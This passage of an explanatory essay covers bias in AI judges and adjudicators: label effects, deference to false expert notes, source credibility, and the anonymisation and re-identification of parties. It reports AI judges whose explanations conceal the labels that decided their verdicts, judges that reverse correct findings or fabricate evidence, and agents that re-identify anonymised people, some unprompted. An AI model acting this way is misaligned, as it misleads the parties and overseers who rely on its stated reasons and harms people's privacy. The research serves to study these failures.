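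The explanations changed with the choices. GPT-4o mini praised the "imaginative setting" of Queneau's science fiction version when the labels were correct, but found the same version "less grounded" when it was labelled as machine-written. At least one of a model's arguments switched sides 96% of the time when its choice changed, and about 1% of the time when it didn't. The match is unsurprising because the models gave their explanations after choosing, but a reader who saw only one of the two explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

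Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often explanations mention the label at all. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, with 100 pairs of each kind. After each pair came a sentence about each text, such as "Story 1 was written by a human author". The researchers then swapped the labels and calculated two figures:

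**Verdict shift rate** = how often the first text wins with labels A and B − how often it wins with labels B and A

**Cue acknowledgment rate** = explanations that mention the label ÷ all explanations

If the first story wins 60% of the time when it is labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 40% of the time when the labels are swapped, the shift rate is 20 points. The paper's text defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report the difference between the two win rates, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. The tables therefore show consistent preferences but could miss erratic ones.

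The table gives averages across the six models, calculated from their individual results.

| Label favoured | Shift, stories | Mentioned, stories | Mentioned, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated author over uneducated | 41.2 points | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| Written in 2025 over 1950 | 28.3 points | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Human author over language model | 21.5 points | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The models also favoured older authors over younger ones, and never mentioned age when judging stories. Sex and ethnicity had little consistent effect. The average shift across all labels was 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The shift was probably larger for stories because their quality is more open to argument.

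A low acknowledgment rate doesn't by itself prove concealment. If a label changes one verdict in five, an honest judge needs to mention it in only about one explanation in five. It is better to compare how often the judge mentions the label with how often the label changes its verdict, and in some cases the gap strongly suggests concealment. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points depending on the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date.

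Two models mentioned the labels in their explanations more often than the paper's title suggests. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%, and Gemma-3-27B did so in 58% and 46%. For stories, Qwen's figures fell to 13% and 5%. In the factual task, Qwen also mentioned ethnicity 46% of the time and Gemma 25%, though it hardly affected their verdicts. A model may therefore mention a label that had no effect on its verdict and omit one that decided it. Similarly, forecasters' reasoning didn't mention the later events that improved their forecasts.

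None of the prompts told these judges to disregard the labels, so the experiment can't show how much such an instruction would have helped. A judge given a sentence about an author's education might reasonably take it as meant to be considered.

### Judges that could check for themselves

An adjudicator that can investigate the facts should depend less on what others tell it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four models that judged whether another AI system had completed a computing task. The judges could open files, query databases and run code. They judged each task first without help, then again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

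After reading the false note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. One task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the work because the expert had failed it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about 10% of their correct verdicts.

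Brown and colleagues used other models to classify what went wrong in the harmful reversals. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of these reversals followed the pattern in the database case, in which the judge found the right answer and then deferred. The smaller models more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence. The Claude judges also gave way more often when they had investigated longer, though perhaps only because hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

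Here the written record does show the influence, as it did when graders openly overrode the answer key.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred to a note much more when it said the work contained an error than when it asked the model to check for one. A court clerk who wants a model to look at a possible problem in Tarnby's evidence should therefore ask whether there is one.

A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also made Sonnet less responsive to correct notes. Among the verdicts Sonnet had got wrong on its own, a note pointing the other way corrected 30% without the warning and only 12% with it. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note Sonnet would see, so it might do less against a cue they hadn't anticipated.

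### Whether the source should count

Most of these experiments treat any effect of a label as an error. Loi thinks that is too simple, and argues for a policy he calls Liberal over one he calls Platonic. Under the Platonic policy, the judge assesses a claim on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. The Liberal policy also lets the judge use what it knows about the source, provided that it does so openly, applies that knowledge to all sides alike and answers challenges to it.

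His main reason is that checking a claim is different from taking someone's word for it. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it. But much of what people tell an AI system is testimony it can't check, so the speaker's knowledge and motives are part of the evidence.

A lorry driver with two convictions for forging delivery records testifies that he delivered Tarnby's hinges on time. His statement contains no reasoning to assess, so a judge who ignored the convictions would have to treat him like any other driver and would throw away some of the best evidence available. Under the Liberal policy the convictions count, but the judge has to say so, and the driver's side can reply that they are twenty years old or that he gains nothing by lying. If a warehouse camera recorded the delivery, the judge can check the recording, and the convictions matter much less.

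An essay being marked is nearly the opposite case. The examiner marks what is on the page, so Loi's policy matches the Platonic one here. The examiner may still have doubts if the student describes interviews that can't be verified, or may suspect that someone else wrote the essay because it is so unlike her other work. Loi would keep such doubts separate from the assessment of the argument. Suspected cheating calls for an inquiry, because taking five marks off for it would punish the student without putting the accusation to her.

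The models he studied often failed to separate these questions. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing at 0.65 when no source was named. It gave the same argument 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his support was unexpected. Each run was one long conversation, so the order of the names may have affected the scores, but in its stated reasons the model counted an unexpected position against the argument in one run and in its favour in the other.

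Loi thinks the second kind of reasoning is better, if the speaker really made the statement and had something to lose by it. Courts reason similarly about admissions. If a Walmart buyer had written that the new hinge specification caused the delay, that email would be among Tarnby's best evidence. A model that found it suspicious for a Walmart buyer to write this would discount the email.

Loi's policy would be difficult to use in a tribunal because it depends on judges stating how the source affected them, and the explanations that Marioriyad and colleagues collected were poor evidence of that. Loi accepts that a model's stated reasons may not describe what produced its rating, so anyone who adopts his policy would still need to swap the labels and compare the verdicts.

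Loi also accepts that two systems could follow his principles and reach different conclusions. That is fine in a debate but unwelcome in a court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes. A more flexible Platonic policy could make rulings more consistent by using fixed rules, such as one that admits convictions for dishonesty only from the past ten years. Loi objects that no list of rules can anticipate what each speaker stands to lose. He is probably right, but a tribunal may reasonably prefer fixed rules because the parties would at least know in advance what could count against them.

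Neither policy would let a model use the impression of Walmart it formed in pretraining. Unlike the driver's convictions, that impression is not in the file, so neither side can dispute it.

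## Removing names from the file

A tribunal that can't trust a model to set aside its impression of Walmart could replace the name before the model reads the file. Law schools and journals already do this for human markers and referees, and it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But the model may recognise Walmart anyway, and removing the name may also remove useful evidence. Finance researchers have studied both problems, because they want to test trading methods on old news without the model recalling what happened next.

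### Headlines without the company

The best-known early test used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked it whether each of about 311,000 headlines was good or bad news for a company's share price. They then simulated a trader who bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. In a second run, they replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah". A headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it, so their program also looked up each company's main products and replaced those.

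A company's name could distort the model's reading of a headline in two ways. Glasserman and Lin give the example of a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter results for 2019 the next day. A model that has learned that the results were poor would call the headline bad news. This is look-ahead bias, and it should raise the trader's returns in a test on old headlines, because the model's training data already includes how the share price reacted. A model that has learned only that Google did well in 2019 might call the headline good news. Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect. It could raise or lower returns, and it can also affect how the model reads news published after its training data ends.

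Hiding the name should remove both, so:

**Return with names − return without names** = look-ahead effect + distraction effect

The table shows the trader's average daily return. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | Before the cutoff | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
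| S&P 500 companies | Before the cutoff | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
| Companies of all sizes | After the cutoff | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| S&P 500 companies | After the cutoff | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

For S&P 500 companies before the cutoff, the names lowered the return by 0.031 percentage points. Look-ahead bias can't lower the return, so the distraction effect must have lowered it by at least that much. After the cutoff, the outcomes weren't in GPT-3.5's training data, yet the names still seemed to lower the return in the S&P 500 group. Those companies are far larger than the typical company in the other group, and GPT-3.5 had presumably learned more about them.

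One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this bad for Allergan when the headline included the name, citing debt and the difficulty of merging, and good when it didn't. Allergan's shares rose 6%, but the deal collapsed six months later. Glasserman and Lin suspect that GPT-3.5's training data covered the collapse, though the model's stated reason didn't mention it.

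They attribute the losses to overconfidence, since some of the worst trades came from headlines that GPT-3.5 would have called neutral without the name, but this leaves out the gains. Among the S&P 500 headlines before the cutoff, the name alone caused a wrong call on 5.0%, which lost 1.38% on average, and a right call on 5.2%, which gained 1.41%, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Knowing the company apparently led GPT-3.5 to make more calls, but not better ones, and the extra trades diluted its average return. An adjudicator with the same tendency might blame Walmart or Tarnby for the delay when the file doesn't establish who caused it.

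The result for companies of all sizes is harder to interpret. Hiding the names raised the average return before the cutoff, but it also raised the share of wrong calls from 18% to 39%.

GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the method has become routine. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), for example, hides the company's name and ticker and any mention of the target price before a model scores an analyst's report.

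### What GPT-4o remembered

Researchers kept hiding names partly because later work found that models have memorized a great deal about the past. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for old economic figures and share prices, giving it only the name of the series and a date. They also showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the publication date.

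| Test | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Share prices of the largest companies, average error | 11% | 27% |
| Share prices of the smallest companies, average error | 25% | 98% |
| Headlines matched to the right year | 98% | 29% |
| Headlines matched to the exact date | 47% | 8% |

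GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies better than those of small ones, as expected if it learned them from text that mentions large companies more often.

GPT-4o followed instructions to ignore information from after a set date inconsistently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for American growth figures from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use nothing from after 2010. When this limit was only in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), GPT-4o still gave the later figures with an average error of 0.05 percentage points. When the question repeated the limit, it declined to answer 38 times out of 51. A limit in the question had less effect for the S&P 500, where telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after the previous day raised its average error only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

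The refusals should do little to reassure a tribunal, because an adjudicator has to decide. Refusing may still be the right response to a request for a figure nobody could have known at the time, so this test is harsher than asking for a forecast under simulated ignorance.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also offer a proof that a model's answers alone can never show whether such an instruction worked. An accurate forecast could come from skill or memory, and a poor one could come from ignorance or from the model imitating a worse forecaster. The proof holds for a single model, but comparing that model with an uninformed twin, like the one Zhang and Stadie trained, would avoid the problem.

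### Rewriting until a model can't name the company

Replacing a name with "Blahblahblah" leaves plenty of other clues. Engelberg and colleagues (2025) developed a more thorough procedure, which they call entity neutering:

1. A language model replaces every identifying term with a placeholder.
2. It paraphrases the text, so that a distinctive phrase is less likely to reveal the company.
3. A separate model reads the result and tries to name the company.
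4. If it succeeds, the first model masks and paraphrases again, until the attempt fails.

They applied this to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models named the right company no more often than chance. For the articles that no model could identify, the original and rewritten versions received the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time and predicted share prices about equally well.

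Lopez-Lira and colleagues got a much worse result when they used the same approach on earnings calls, in which executives discuss company finances with investors. GPT-4o named the company from a masked opening statement in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft. It also named 66% of large companies, 41% of medium-sized ones and 31% of small ones.

The length of the text probably explains much of the difference. When GPT-4o was given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, it named the company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. When it was given at least ten masked headlines from the same month, it named the company 56% of the time. A dispute file with a contract and months of emails is much closer in length to an earnings call than to a headline.

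GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one earnings call, although the masking had removed the names, places, dates and figures. The remaining text, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe as generic business language, still contained two clues that a search for company names would have missed. The speaker mentions "design centers", which is what Ethan Allen calls its shops, and says that a change in the tax laws helped earnings, which fits early 2018.

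A model can also recognise a company from text it has not seen before. GPT-4o identified the company from 29% of the groups of masked headlines published after its cutoff and 21% of those published before it. There were only 133 later groups, so the increase means little, but the results don't show the drop one would expect if recognition depended on remembering the headlines. A model could therefore recognise Walmart in a dispute that arose last week, even with the name removed.

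The masking may have failed even if a model doesn't name the company. The model may still associate the text with large retailers in general, or it might recall the name if asked a different question. The final check in the neutering procedure catches only what the second model can state.

### What anonymising loses

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when identifying details are removed. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how positive 7,382 earnings calls were, then tested how well the ratings explained the share price's reaction. All the calls took place after the model's cutoff, so the outcomes couldn't have been in its training data, and any loss of accuracy had to come from the missing details.

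The researchers masked the calls with three different tools. GPT-4o-mini still identified 82% of the companies after a small name-finding program had masked the text, 57% after a larger one and 19% after a language model.

After the larger name-finding program was used to anonymise the texts, the ratings explained 7.0% of the variation in price reactions, down from 7.8%. That is a modest loss, but the original ratings contained nearly everything useful in the anonymised ones. When Wu and colleagues used both ratings to explain the price reaction, the weight on the anonymised rating fell to a third of what it had been when used alone. The loss from anonymising was larger for small companies, for ambiguous texts and when a bigger model did the rating.

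This seems to contradict Glasserman and Lin, who found that removing names helped. Wu and colleagues removed much more, including figures, dates and people's names, and used a newer model that may make better use of its background knowledge. They found that removing figures badly hurt the results, but so did removing the names of companies and executives, so the extra masking can't fully explain the difference.

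The paper's own example shows why a name can help. An annual income of $10 million would be disastrous for Apple but excellent for a company that had never made a profit. If the placeholders hide both the name and the amount, the model can't distinguish between these cases.

For a tribunal, losing the figures is very different from losing the names. The figures are evidence, and a model without them will judge the case badly. But an adjudicator is often supposed to do without the help that a forecaster gets from the name. If the buyer's size matters, the file can state it.

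Small changes in an estimate matter more in a dispute than in research. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) used financial news to estimate how far trouble at one bank would spread to the rest of the system. Hiding the names of eight banks changed the estimates by roughly 12% to 14% but did not change the overall conclusion. In the chairs case, the amount is itself the decision, and a 12% change in a $50,000 award would be $6,000.

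### Names in legal texts

Removing the real names lowered a model's score only slightly in the one legal test that measured the effect. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,314 passages from American judgments, each citing an earlier case, and asked it to choose which of five summaries stated what the earlier case had decided. Arvin then had GPT-4o-mini replace the case names and citations with false ones and repeated the test. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.744 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

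Arvin takes this as evidence that GPT-4o was reading the passages rather than reciting memorised cases, but concedes that it isn't conclusive. The facts stayed in the text, so the model could still have recognised some cases. Matching a summary to a passage is also much easier than deciding who should win. The replacement names weren't always neutral either. In one passage, GPT-4o-mini replaced Allstate, an insurance company, with Nationwide, another insurer.

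Courts in several European countries publish judgments without the parties' names. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court to test whether models could identify the parties anyway. Across 7,673 rulings from 2019, two small models trained on legal text together identified one person. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it repeatedly answered that the person wasn't named in the text. This may be more because it was trained to protect privacy than because it couldn't guess.

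The models did much better when they had other information about the person. The researchers had used newspaper articles to work out by hand who was involved in seven rulings. No model could name any of the seven from the ruling alone, but GPT-4 named five when a program searched a collection of articles and gave it the most relevant passages. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of Wikipedia biographies with the name removed. The two results are compatible because most people in Swiss rulings are much more obscure than people with long Wikipedia pages. They suggest that a placeholder would hide Tarnby's identity quite well but Walmart's rather badly.

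Fame also makes a writer easier to recognise. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models could identify who wrote thousands of quotations. Accuracy rose steadily with the writer's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named only about a quarter of the writers, though the collection included many little-known people. If the chairs file quotes Walmart's published rules for suppliers, a model is more likely to recognise them than anything Tarnby has written.

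Berman and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 could name the novelist Alice Walker as the source of a quotation when asked directly, but didn't mention her when asked to describe the context in which it was written. An anonymised award that never mentions Walmart is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the company.

### Recognition by newer models

The Swiss experiment is three years old, and the reassuring half of its results now looks outdated. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models released in October 2026 read masked news about a company and chose which of four similar companies it concerned. They were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how often each company is in the news. An open-weight model was right 32% of the time. The paper's conclusion that "masking hides names, not companies" is fair, even though choosing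 from four names is easier than producing one unaided.

Private individuals can now also be identified if they have left some trace online. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The interviews described each person's work but left out direct identifiers. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people without web search, and the best models named about 48% with it.

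Wen and Li then tried three defences on a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify:

- Masking names, places and organisations still left 85% of the interviews identifiable by at least one model.
- Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate. Some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors.
- An instruction to protect privacy cut average success from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

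These percentages overstate the risk to an ordinary party, because everyone in the study had a public web page and the researchers told the models to identify them. But Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people without being asked, though less often than when asked. A tribunal that anonymises its files should at least turn off web search.

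### A redacted chairs file

Suppose Walmart's buyer sent Tarnby this invented email:

> All 20,000 chairs must reach the Bentonville warehouse by 3 May. Walmart will reject late deliveries. Please upload the new hinge drawing to Retail Link.

A program that replaces names and places might produce this:

> All 20,000 chairs must reach the [PLACE 1] warehouse by 3 May. [COMPANY A] will reject late deliveries. Please upload the new hinge drawing to Retail Link.

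Retail Link is Walmart's website for its suppliers, so the buyer's identity is still obvious. The program could easily miss it, because both words are ordinary English. A more careful version might read:

> All [NUMBER 1] chairs must reach the warehouse by [DATE 1]. [COMPANY A] will reject late deliveries. Please upload the new hinge drawing to the supplier website.

The file now lacks the evidence the model needs to work out that the chairs arrived nine days late, or to judge whether eleven employees could have refitted that many hinges in a week. It would be better to keep the quantity and count the days from the order, so that 3 May becomes "day 60" and the delivery date becomes "day 69". The hinge specification has to stay, because the dispute is about it.

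Even the best version describes a retailer that buys 20,000 folding chairs at once. Few U.S. retailers do that, and a model asked to guess which one it was would probably start with Walmart. Its impression of Walmart could influence the award even if it wasn't certain of the guess.

Recognition also spoils the measurement of the name effect. The comparison between "Walmart" and "Company A" assumes that the model doesn't know who Company A is. If it does know in some runs, and reacts in those runs exactly as it would to the name, then:

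**Measured name effect** = true effect × (1 − share of "Company A" runs in which the model recognises Walmart)

If identifying the buyer as Walmart adds 10 points to Tarnby's award, and the model identifies Walmart in 60% of the placeholder runs, the measured effect is only 10 × 0.4 = 4 points. If the model always identifies Walmart, the measured effect is zero and the tribunal would wrongly conclude that the name makes no difference. This is a serious risk with real files, because even GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of ten anonymous scientific papers.

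A tribunal can check for this by asking the model, in a separate session, to name Company A. It can also replace Walmart with an invented retailer and rename the supplier website to match.

### When the law needs the name

An arbitrator can decide most contract disputes without knowing the parties' names. If Walmart had already accepted two late deliveries from Tarnby without complaint, that might affect how an arbitrator reads the contract, but the file could describe those deliveries just as well if it called Walmart "Company A".

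Defamation cases are different because a model that reads about "Person A" can't tell what that person has to prove. In American law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove only negligence.

The tribunal could divide the work between two sessions. The first would see the name and decide, from the evidence in the file, whether the claimant is a public figure. The second would receive only that finding and decide whether the publisher was reckless. This might work for a claim about a minor celebrity, but not for one about a president, because the disputed article would identify the claimant in every paragraph. Nobody could safely paraphrase the article either, since the case depends on its exact words. Damages raise the same difficulty, because they depend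 partly on the claimant's earlier reputation.

Trademark disputes can be even harder to anonymise. If Walmart sued a furniture shop called "Wallmart Chairs", the court would have to compare the two names, which it couldn't do if they were replaced with "Mark A" and "Mark B". American law also protects famous marks against uses that weaken or tarnish them, even when customers don't confuse the two businesses. A mark qualifies only if it is widely recognised by the general public, so Walmart's fame would be part of its case.

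The model's familiarity with Walmart's mark would still be poor evidence that the mark is famous, because a model learns about thousands of brands that most shoppers have never heard of. Walmart should have to prove its fame with surveys, sales figures and advertising figures, which the furniture shop can challenge.
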